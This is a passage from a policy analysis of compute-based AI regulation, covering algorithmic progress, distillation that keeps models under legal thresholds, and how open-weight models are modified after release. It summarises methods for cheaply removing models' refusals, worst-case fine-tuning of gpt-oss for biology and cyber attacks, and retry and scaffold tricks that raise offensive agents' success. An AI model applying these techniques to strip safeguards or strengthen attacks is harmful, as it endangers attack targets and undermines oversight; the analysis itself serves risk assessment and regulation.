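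The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of catastrophic risks from advanced AI, gives a still higher figure. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. The estimate is based on the models that reached each level with the least compute, and it includes improvements made after pre-training. "Catch-up" means reaching a level that someone has already reached, which is usually easier than reaching it first.

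The top of MIRI's range is probably too high. Later developers had more opportunity to train for the benchmarks, or to train on the test questions by accident, which would make their models look more capable than they are. Many later models also reason at length, so some of the compute apparently saved in training is instead used when people run the model. Yet MIRI's catch-up estimate is closer than the others to the situation of a developer who releases open weights some time after a closed competitor. It also allows for learning from the competitor's model. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, so their sixfold figure leaves out one of the least compute-intensive ways to catch up.

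The table shows what each rate would mean for a capability that initially requires 10^25 FLOP. The last column shows how long the requirement takes to fall tenfold, for example from the American threshold of 10^26 to the European one of 10^25.

| Estimate | Yearly reduction | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' 2024 paper | 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 25 months |
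| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| MIRI, low end | 16 times | 6.3 × 10^23 | 3.9 × 10^22 | 10 months |
| MIRI, high end | 60 times | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^21 | 7 months |

At the sixfold rate, two years lower the requirement to nearly 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the European Commission begins to treat a model as general-purpose. After the same two years, a developer who stays just under the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP could match abilities that once took 9 × 10^25 FLOP if the rate is threefold, or 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP if it is sixfold, which is above the American threshold.

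The calculation assumes that the same yearly rate applies to large and small training runs, which may be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefit grows with compute: the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data. If a method helps large training runs more than small ones, part of the apparent steady progress over time comes from developers using more compute. A developer using little compute would then gain less than the yearly rate suggests. This makes the bottom row of the table especially doubtful. Its 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP would train a one-billion-parameter model on only about 470 billion tokens, which seems too little to match an advanced model from two years earlier.

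Restricting large computers would probably not stop the decline either. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute needed to develop each one. Half would have been possible under a limit of eight Nvidia H100 chips, or of the compute used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. Small laboratories can therefore keep discovering better methods, even if some of those methods are most useful to people with large clusters.

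*The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that regulators would have to lower a threshold as soon as developers could train a catastrophically dangerous model beneath it. It adds that such a model might eventually take so little compute that someone could train it on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor, or in the extreme case on a single consumer graphics card. Rules based on compute would then no longer work.

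The threshold does not necessarily have to fall as fast as compute requirements do. Heim and Koessler treat the rate of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast a regulator might need to lower it, because society can adapt in the meantime. For example, a model's ability to exploit one kind of software flaw is less useful to an attacker once most companies have fixed it. This argument is most convincing for well-defended targets. Hospitals and small firms often run old software, so an attacker can keep using a downloaded model against them for years.

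### Getting below the threshold before release

Algorithmic progress reduces the compute that every developer needs, whether or not they intend to avoid the law. A developer can also save compute by starting from existing models. Pistillo and Villalobos examine several ways to do this before a model's public release, each requiring access to something different.

Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. A developer can use its own model as the teacher, download an open-weight one, or pay to use a closed one where the terms allow it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation can cut compute by up to about tenfold. One of their examples is Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that a team of six trained on outputs from GPT-4 and ChatGPT, using about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute.

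That figure is an upper bound, and some of the evidence for it is indirect. Several examples show only that the student is smaller than its teacher, not that it is equally capable. In the only comparison given between distilled and ordinary models of equal performance, the best distilled models needed 60 percent less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction. Most of the models were also small and old by current standards. A student is most likely to match its teacher on the skills that the teacher's outputs demonstrate, so a developer who wants one particular ability may need less compute than one who wants to copy everything.

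Under the European rules, the compute used to train a teacher model does not count toward the total for a student trained on its output. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 200 billion active parameters, using 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and keeps it private. It then trains a student with 30 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens, all generated by the teacher. Training the student takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating the tokens takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, or 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which the company must count if it keeps the data private. The student's total is 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

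Pistillo and Villalobos call this arrangement an "incognito" teacher and note that it works only if regulators fail to check for models that developers never release. Fenwick, an American law firm, considers a similar plan in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* and doubts that it would succeed, because the AI Act allows the Commission to identify high-impact capabilities by benchmarks and other technical tools as well as by compute. The Commission would still need a reason other than the compute figure to examine the student model.

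In a related technique from reinforcement learning, a new agent copies or builds on the behaviour of a trained one. In kickstarting, the old agent demonstrates the task, and the new one can eventually surpass it. In one experiment, a kickstarted agent needed about a tenth as many training steps to match an agent trained from scratch. In reincarnation, developers reuse earlier agents or their results to shorten the next training run. Experimenters cut compute by a factor of 10 to 15 when they only wanted to match the earlier agent, but by a factor of 2 to 5 when they wanted to surpass it. Copying an existing ability thus saves more compute than extending it, just as developers who are catching up progress faster than the leaders. These experiments did not involve large language models, so the factors may not carry over to them.

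In model expansion, a developer uses the weights of a smaller model to build part of a larger network, adds new parameters, and continues training. The smaller model's developer already has its weights, and anyone can obtain them if the model is open. The larger network learns faster because part of it already works. Pistillo and Villalobos report that this saves 20 to 76 percent of the compute. The 76 percent figure comes from an image-recognition model. For individual language models, they report savings mostly between about 20 and 60 percent, and those models too are small and old.

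Expansion can keep a model under the compute threshold only if the model would not otherwise have been far above it. A 20 percent saving would bring a model that needed 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP down to 10^25. A 60 percent saving would do the same for a model that needed 2.5 × 10^25, and a 76 percent saving for one that needed about 4.2 × 10^25. A developer in the EU must also count the compute used to train any existing weights that it builds into a new model. Counting it would barely reduce the saving in one experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, because training the small model that was expanded took only 1 percent of the total compute.

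Distillation is therefore the more serious gap. It can save more compute, it leaves the largest share of the compute uncounted, and it needs only a model's outputs, which any paying customer can get from a closed model. The savings can also combine with algorithmic progress. If better methods cut the requirement from 10^25 to 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP over two years, a further 2.5-fold saving would bring it to about 1.1 × 10^23. This is a rough lower estimate because the two effects may overlap.

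### The first dangerous model and later ones

Defenders of compute thresholds are usually concerned with dangers that no model yet poses. Transformer argues that a new ability, such as substantial help with a biological weapon, will probably appear first in a model trained with more compute than any before it. The best language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, and the leading companies were planning still larger runs. If regulators test every model that exceeds the previous compute record, they have a good chance of finding the new danger early.

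There is fairly good evidence that training compute predicts which model will be the first to have an ability. When everyone has access to similar methods, the developer with the most compute should usually reach a new level of capability first. Compute used by the leading developers grew about fourfold a year from 2010, according to Heim and Koessler, and capability rose with it.

The pattern has exceptions even among the most advanced models. Epoch AI, where several members of the Rosetta Stone team work, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which it released earlier that year. OpenAI has not published either figure. GPT-5 is still clearly more capable. Ho and colleagues scored it at 2.65 in its high-reasoning setting, and GPT-4.5 at 2.09. Based on their average slope, a developer who kept GPT-4.5's methods would have needed about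 28 times as much compute to close that gap. The slopes for their three model families give a range of 16 to 106 times.

Part of GPT-5's advantage came from reasoning at length, which uses compute after training and does not count towards a threshold. The comparison shows that a rule for testing only models above the previous compute record could miss the most capable one. A European regulator might well have examined both models, since nothing in the comparison suggests that GPT-5 fell below 10^25 FLOP.

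Regulating open weights depends on the stronger claim that later models with a dangerous ability will also be high-compute models. The scaling laws don't imply this, because they describe what more compute achieves with a fixed method. A later developer can use better methods, learn from the first model's outputs, or start from weights someone else has released. The estimates of algorithmic progress are direct evidence against the claim, since they measure how quickly later models reach earlier levels of performance with less compute. Transformer acknowledges in a closing note that dangerous capabilities will likely "trickle down to smaller models", but leaves the problem aside because the article deals only with how they first emerge.

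Suppose a closed model trained with 10^26 FLOP is the first that can carry out a serious cyberattack. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover it. If the compute needed for the same ability falls sixfold a year, another developer could train a model with that ability for just under 10^25 FLOP about 15 months later and publish the weights without crossing the threshold. At a threefold rate, this would take about 25 months. The threshold would then cover the closed model, which its developer could still monitor and withdraw, but not the open-weight model, which nobody could monitor or withdraw.

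The threshold will still cover some, possibly many, later open-weight models with abilities that closed models had first. Developers who follow the leaders are also buying more chips, and many will use far more compute than a particular dangerous skill requires, because they have reason to attract customers with the best model they can afford. But these models will be covered because their developers chose to use that much compute, and a model trained with less could be just as useful to an attacker.

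Catching the first model with a dangerous ability can still help with later ones. If its developer reports the ability, regulators learn what to test for and defenders gain time to prepare before an open model has it. The time gained depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in offensive skill, which researchers can measure directly. The benefit also depends on whether regulators can find the later models without relying on the same compute figure.

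## What can be added to a model after its weights are released

A test before release measures only the version of the model that the developer publishes. People who download it can remove its refusals, train it further, or improve its performance without changing the weights by using a better scaffold or more inference compute. These methods differ greatly in how much they cost and how much capability they add.

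Refusals can be removed cheaply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200. *Automated draft from LLL*, a second-hand online summary, reports that a tester cut the refusals of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 from 100 percent to 5 percent for under $500 while keeping its core capabilities. Removing refusals does not give a model new abilities, and some models have few refusals to remove. GLM-5.2, for example, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

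Testing how much ability someone can add to a model is harder than testing the ability it already has, because the tester has to try to add more. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) wrote that they knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing this by training the model for harm before release.

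### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight reasoning models, in August 2025. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as they report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget of $1 million to $10 million, who still could not train a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning tools, which are probably better than those most attackers would have.

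OpenAI's safety framework rates a model's biological capability as "High" if the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI reports in the gpt-oss model card that the unmodified model stayed below High in every category the company tracks. The researchers judged the modified versions by comparing them with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had also rated below High. A modified gpt-oss that was weaker than o3 would presumably be below High too.

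For biology, the researchers trained the model to answer specialist questions and to use a web browser. Its scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because it had stopped refusing. On long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, it passed the approximate expert score of 20 percent. It remained worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though they had added training data to address this. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average.

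The modified model also generally outperformed the open-weight models then available (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking), though mostly by a small margin. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already download. For the same reason, the study doesn't show how dangerous the rivals could become if fine-tuned.

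For cybersecurity, the researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which the solver must find a hidden piece of text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. The model's score on these rose by less than the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. On five cyber ranges, simulated networks that require a chain of steps, every model failed every time unless the researchers gave it hints.

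The gain was small partly because the original model had never refused a cyber test, so removing refusals didn't help. The web browser hardly helped either, because the trained model didn't try to use it in 74 percent of cases and browsing turned up useful information in only 4 percent. Most failures happened because the model misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools or gave up on promising approaches, and had little to do with security knowledge. OpenAI had already trained it extensively to carry out long tasks, and further training on a few hundred security puzzles did little to improve that skill.

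This is reassuring about gpt-oss, but less so about its successors. If weak general skills limit a model's ability to carry out attacks, ordinary progress will remove that limit. A developer who wants a better programming assistant will train the model to manage its time and recover from errors, and people who download it will get those abilities without having to add them.

### How far the result can be trusted

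OpenAI tested its own model, and the results contributed to its decision to publish the weights. It invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review its methods under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published review (METR, 2025). METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR considered five of its six most urgent recommendations implemented, including those for further checks on a biology test and more relevant training data.

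METR's sixth request was for clear criteria for what counts as High. OpenAI replied that it had registered biology thresholds internally before the test, but it did not share them. Outsiders can see that the modified gpt-oss generally scored below o3, but they can't check how far either model was from the level at which OpenAI would have withheld the weights.

METR's review was also narrow. METR could recommend only what OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days, and OpenAI did not ask it to consider attackers with more resources than the study assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. Someone with little money could start from that version. Because people can build on retraining that others have paid for, a single attacker's budget does not reliably limit what may eventually be done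 with a public model.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's best performance. Their training data was small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their scaffolds were basic, while other researchers had improved results with scaffolds that divide a task among several copies of a model. They also warn against judging each release only by how much danger it adds beyond that of the models already available. If every new open model is slightly more dangerous than the last, each developer can truthfully claim to add little even as the total danger grows.

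### Getting more from the same weights

People can also improve an attacker's results with little or no training. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, measured how far an attacker could go with a small budget and no outside help, meaning no expert advice and no stronger model to learn from. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and considered five kinds of freedom that the attacker has:

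- making repeated attempts at the same task until one works;
- allowing more rounds of commands and responses within each attempt;
- letting the model revise its instructions after a failure;
- training the model on its own successful attempts;
- letting the model redesign the scaffold's workflow, the sequence of steps it follows.

Only self-training changes the weights. The researchers allowed eight hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip, at a total cost of less than $36. They used 36 challenges from a competition for high-school students, and the basic system solved an average of 58 percent of them in one attempt. Within the budget, the success rate rose to over 81 percent, a relative increase of more than 40 percent. Revising the instructions after each failure helped most.

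Cyberattacks suit this approach because an attacker can usually tell whether an attempt has worked. Someone who gains access to a protected file doesn't need an expert to confirm it. The attacker can therefore keep trying and ignore the failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time would have a 51 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts. In practice, a model fails at some tasks however often it tries, and Wei and colleagues found that the gains shrank as the number of attempts grew.

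The formula also helps interpret their headline result. The starting figure of 58 percent is for one attempt, while the improved figure counts a task as solved if any of several attempts solves it. If every task were equally hard and the attempts independent, a second attempt would raise 58 percent to 82 percent. Much of the gain may therefore come from repeated attempts rather than greater skill, though an attacker who can retry freely gets the same result either way.

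How freely an attacker can retry depends on the target. Someone looking for flaws in a downloaded program can restore it after each failure. On a live system, repeated failed logins may lock an account or alert the defenders. An attacker who expects only one chance has to improve the model beforehand, through self-training or a better workflow, and both take more resources than retrying. Wei and colleagues found that self-training on just 33 successful attempts improved a model's performance on new tasks of the same kind. Training for longer on the same examples made the model's attempts less varied, so extra attempts helped less.

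OpenAI's results for gpt-oss seem to contradict theirs. Running the model many times on biology questions and taking the most common answer did not improve accuracy. In cybersecurity, letting the model choose the best of several next steps helped only slightly. But taking the most common answer is different from retrying until an attempt succeeds, because most runs can give the same wrong answer. On the professional security challenges, more attempts did raise the chance of success, but slowly. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75 percent. They thought this might be practical for someone searching open-source code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to remain unnoticed on a live network.

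Together, the studies suggest that inference compute adds most when the task is within the model's reach and success is easy to check. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a capability that requires 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that reasons longer and makes repeated attempts. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss show that inference compute can't always replace training compute in this way, since hundreds of attempts helped the model less on hard tasks than a few helped a weaker model on easy ones.

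### How little of this appears in a compute count

The costs above can be converted into operations. Eight H100 hours for $36 is $4.50 an hour. If a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, about 40 percent of its rated peak, one dollar buys about 3.2 × 10^17 operations. The table compares the changes with the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

| Change | Cost | Approximate compute | Share of 10^25 FLOP |
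|---|---|---|---|
| Improving Qwen2.5-32B-Coder's attacks | Under $36 | 1.2 × 10^19 | 0.0001% |
| Removing most of Kimi K2.5's refusals | Under $500 | 1.6 × 10^20 | 0.002% |
| Further training, at the low end of the budget assumed for gpt-oss | $1 million | 3.2 × 10^23 | 3% |
| Further training, at the high end of that budget | $10 million | 3.2 × 10^24 | 32% |

The cheap changes would not noticeably alter the compute total even if someone added them to it. For a model trained with exactly 10^25 FLOP, even $9 million of further training would fall within the European Commission's 30 percent margin of error. In practice, the developer counts only the compute it used itself. How the law treats downstream modifiers is a separate question, but a modifier who spends a few hundred dollars will not come close to any compute threshold a legislator could sensibly choose.

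Compute used to run the finished model is also left out. Ansari compares the European threshold, the revoked American order and the British approach, and finds that none of them imposes duties based on inference. A model's official training compute also stays the same when a user pays for more attempts or writes a better scaffold.

### Stronger starting points in 2026

The two studies used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, from 2024, and gpt-oss, from August 2025. Open-weight models have improved a great deal since then. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests that the British and American governments' AI testing institutes ran in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, according to TechInformed. Forkast reports that it completed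 the whole attack in one of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens.

OpenAI used different cyber ranges in 2025, so the scores are not directly comparable. But Kimi K3 started from a much higher level than gpt-oss, which completed none of OpenAI's ranges without hints. An attempt also takes little compute. With 104 billion active parameters, Kimi K3 needs about 2 × 10^19 operations to process 100 million tokens, or about 1/500,000 of the European threshold.

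The test of Kimi K2.5 is the nearest recent counterpart to OpenAI's study, but its reported result concerns removing refusals while preserving existing abilities, not how much capability a well-funded attacker could add. That amount could be larger or smaller than for gpt-oss. A stronger model solves more tasks during training and so has more successes to learn from, but its developer may already have given it most of the useful practice, as OpenAI seems to have done with gpt-oss. Finding out would require repeating OpenAI's experiment on a model like Kimi K3.

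### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Developers have tried to train models to resist modification. According to Casper and colleagues, independent testers have usually overcome these defences within several hundred steps of further training, where one step is one adjustment of the weights. The best-known alternative is to remove dangerous material from the training data before the first training run, so the model never learns it.

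O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to lack certain biological knowledge that is harmless in itself but stands in for knowledge useful in making a weapon. Their filter searched each document for suspicious terms, such as "pathogen". In one version, the researchers discarded every document with at least two of these terms, about 8 percent of the main training set. In another, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents for the final stage of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the compute used to train a model.

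The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the removed subject when they could not see a list of possible answers. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and common sense. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material by training them for up to 10,000 more steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after this training, which was more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood.

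The attack was nevertheless small. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or roughly $150 at the hourly price used above. The 305 million tokens are about 1/1,800 of the number the models were originally trained on. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They suggest that suitable data may be a bigger obstacle than compute, because the dataset and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to create. Really dangerous material might be even harder to collect, but nobody has established how much of it an attacker would need.

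Filtering also failed to stop the models from answering a question when the researchers included a scientific abstract containing the answer. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of dangerous subjects, prevented this, but further training on unrelated encyclopedia articles soon undid the safeguard. No combination of defences withstood both further training and a supplied text. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right document can also read it, so the model may add less in such cases. This is less reassuring when the difficulty lies in understanding the document or combining many of them.

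The evidence comes from multiple-choice tests of small models that could not hold a conversation. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent on the original test, compared with 25 percent for random guessing, so they had to remove questions that models could guess. Larger models might also work out some of the missing knowledge from what remains. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether larger models would need more thorough filtering.

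OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss seems less favourable to filtering. The company used about half as much of several biological datasets as it had for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. With refusals removed from both, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as expected from its general ability. But halving a dataset is very different from removing nearly every document on a subject, because a model can still learn a fact from the remaining half, especially if many documents repeat it. The result shows that mild reductions achieve little, but not what thorough filtering would do for a model of that size.

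### Why filtering is harder for cyber skills

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. Much specialised biology is like this. A model can learn to write a business letter or fix a program without reading about how a virus adapts to a new host.

Offensive cyber skill overlaps far more with useful work. To break into a system, a model must read code, understand how programs use memory and networks, notice mistakes and test whether an idea works. Programmers need the same skills to repair software. Removing every document that teaches these skills from the training data would ruin the model as a programming assistant, while removing only explicit attack manuals would leave most of the skill intact. Casper and colleagues give offensive hacking and defensive security as an example of this problem, and say it is unclear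 how far filtering can limit such closely connected abilities.

The gpt-oss results support the same conclusion. If the model failed mainly because it planned poorly and used tools badly, a filter aimed at security texts would not have affected the skills that decide whether an attack succeeds. An attacker could also supply missing details when running the model. Security researchers publish descriptions of software flaws so that others can fix them, and a scaffold with web access can retrieve these descriptions for an attack.

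Cybersecurity is also less constrained by the shortage of training data that may limit dangerous capability in biology. A model can practise on copies of software or on security puzzles, and a computer can check whether each attempt succeeded. Wei and colleagues needed no expert to label the 33 successful attempts they used. Their tasks were easy, and OpenAI's much larger effort barely improved gpt-oss on professional challenges, so self-generated practice does not guarantee expertise. Still, an attacker can generate practice data for the price of the compute, while testing a biological procedure requires a laboratory.

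### What a test before release has to assume

A developer about to publish weights should assume that some users will remove the refusals, and measure what the model can do without them. The tests should also give the model web access, relevant documents and a good scaffold, since attackers can provide these. Wei and colleagues recommend increasing the number of attempts and the length of each one until performance stops improving, and publishing evidence that it has stopped. The developer should report results for targets that allow repeated attempts separately from results for live systems, where a single failure may expose the attacker.

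Further training is harder to test fully. Testers can choose a budget and train the model for harmful tasks, as OpenAI did, but the result applies only to that budget, data and method. Casper and colleagues list many other changes that few people have tested against modern defences, including merging one model with another, deleting parts of it and compressing it. Testing every combination would cost too much, and researchers have not agreed on which ones testers can safely skip.

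Toh and Jain conclude that testing the original model reveals little about its modified versions. This is right if the test covers only the model as released, but OpenAI's study shows that a developer can learn more by modifying the model first. The study is reasonable evidence that, with 2025 methods, a few million dollars would not have turned gpt-oss into an expert attacker. Such tests can prove that a model can be made dangerous, but they can't rule it out, because someone with better data or a better method may succeed where the testers failed. For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues describe their own attacks as giving only a lower bound on the worst case.

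That bound weakens over time. The released weights stay the same, but users will have newer scaffolds to run the model with, and larger datasets and the outputs of stronger models to train it on. A developer can repeat the tests as methods improve and warn defenders about what it finds.

This uncertainty matters more the closer a model already is to causing serious harm. Because gpt-oss completed none of its cyber ranges without hints, the practical conclusion would hold even if testers had underestimated it somewhat. Underestimating Kimi K3 would matter more. If its true success rate on the simulated company network is one in ten, as its single success suggests, an attacker who tried seven similar networks would have a 52 percent chance of breaking into at least one, even without further training.

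## How the law counts a modified model

The AI Act places its duties on a model's provider, but it does not specify when a downstream modifier, someone other than the original developer who changes a released model, becomes a provider too. The European Commission answered this question in its 2025 guidelines, again relying on training compute.

### The one-third rule

Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a change as significant if it took more than a third of the original model's training compute.

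Modifiers often don't know how much compute was used to train the original model. An industry submission on the draft guidelines, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, pointed out that developers would have to disclose this figure only to the authorities. The Commission therefore added two fallbacks for modifiers who cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it. If the original model has systemic risk, the limit is one third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Otherwise it is one third of 10^23, or 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

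The fallbacks are usually stricter than the main rule. If an ordinary model took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, someone who knows that figure can add about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP without becoming a provider, while someone who doesn't know it can add only one fiftieth as much.

The limit grows with the original model because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute, and the Commission wanted to treat modifiers of large and small models equally. As a result, someone can add up to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP to a model trained with 10^26 without becoming a provider. That is more than three times the compute at which the Act presumes that a new model has systemic risk.

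A modifier that becomes the provider of a general-purpose model without systemic risk has the basic duties only for the modification. It must document its changes, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on all the duties for models with systemic risk.

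A different rule applies to the original developer. The Commission treats everything the developer does, or others do on its behalf, from the start of the main pre-training run as part of the same model's life, including work after release. The developer must keep its documentation current and, for a model with systemic risk, keep assessing that risk. The industry submission called this uneven, because developers would have to record minor updates while outside modifiers below the limit would not. The difference also matters for safety, because a developer that uses a little extra training to make a systemic-risk model better at breaking into computers has duties that cover the change, but an outsider who does the same thing takes on none.

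The Act has separate rules for products that contain a model. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank report, notes that a company can trigger new duties by repurposing an ordinary product for a high-risk use. Those rules concern what the product is for, so they do little about a general-purpose model that someone has made more dangerous.

### How much training the rule allows

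The hardware-based method converts these limits into chips and time. The Commission gives the Nvidia H100 a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. At about 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10^14, eight chip-hours (one H100 running for eight hours) come to:

8 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP

This is nearly 300,000 times less than the limit of one third of 10^25 operations. A thousand H100s perform about 10^24 operations in 30 days, less than a third of the limit, and would need about 96 days to reach it. At the price of $4.50 per chip-hour used earlier, those 96 days would cost about $10 million, the top of the budget that OpenAI assumed for an attacker in its tests of gpt-oss.

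These figures assume that every chip runs for the whole period and that all of its work counts as training. The Commission's examples assume that chips reach 50 percent of their peak speed, which would raise the totals by a quarter. Lower-precision arithmetic could roughly double an H100's speed, and the Commission counts those operations the same as higher-precision ones. Even with both changes, the month-long run would reach only about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

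The table applies the rule to four original models.

| Original model | Limit for a modifier | 1,000 H100s for 30 days | Duties above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk, trained with 10^26 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^25 | Below | All systemic-risk duties |
| Systemic risk, compute unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 | Below | All systemic-risk duties |
| No systemic risk, trained with 10^24 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^23 | Above | Basic duties, for the modification only |
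| No systemic risk, compute unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 | Above | Basic duties, for the modification only |

Eight chip-hours fall below all four limits, and below the lowest by a factor of nearly 3,000.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 compares a model's total training compute with 10^26 operations and has no one-third rule. The total, under the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A developer that trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then adds 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning has therefore made a frontier model.

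The outcome is less clear when two companies share the work. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the count as cumulative but does not specify whose compute counts. To be a frontier developer under the statute, a person must have "used, or intend[] to use" enough compute to meet the threshold. The most natural reading is that each company counts only the compute it uses itself. On that reading, if one company publishes a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and another adds 3 × 10^25, neither is a frontier developer, even though the finished model's total exceeds 10^26. A lawyer could argue the opposite, because the definition refers to a total that includes the original run.

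On the natural reading, someone who spends a few hundred dollars modifying an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations also has no duties. The original developer must publish a new transparency report only when it releases a substantially modified version itself. A large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, defined modification more broadly. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill's definition of "post-training modification" included removing safeguards, giving a model access to tools and combining it with other software, none of which needs much compute.

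According to the law firm Alston & Bird, New York's original RAISE Act also applied to a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. At the H100 price used above, $5 million buys about 1.6 × 10^24 operations, so the act could have covered a model with about one sixtieth of the compute in its general threshold. This would have narrowed the gap the EU leaves by not counting the teacher's training.

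It is uncertain whether that clause survived the amendments to the RAISE Act. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed them on 27 March 2026. The National Law Review described distilled models as still covered, but its article appeared before the amendments became law. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) reports that the amendments brought the act closer to California's law, whose definition of a frontier model does not mention distillation.

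### Cursor's model and Kimi K2.5

Commercial developers can far exceed the one-third limit. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, released a coding model called Composer 2 in March 2026. Particle's *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* reports that an outside developer found a reference to Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's open-weight model, in Cursor's system. Anysphere then confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, and a co-founder acknowledged that the launch announcement should have mentioned it. Moonshot did not object, and in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), it described Cursor's use of the model as part of an authorised commercial partnership.

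Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two stages of training. The developers first continued pre-training Kimi K2.5 on data that was mostly code. They then adjusted all of the model's parameters through reinforcement learning on programming tasks, in a setting that closely imitated the product.

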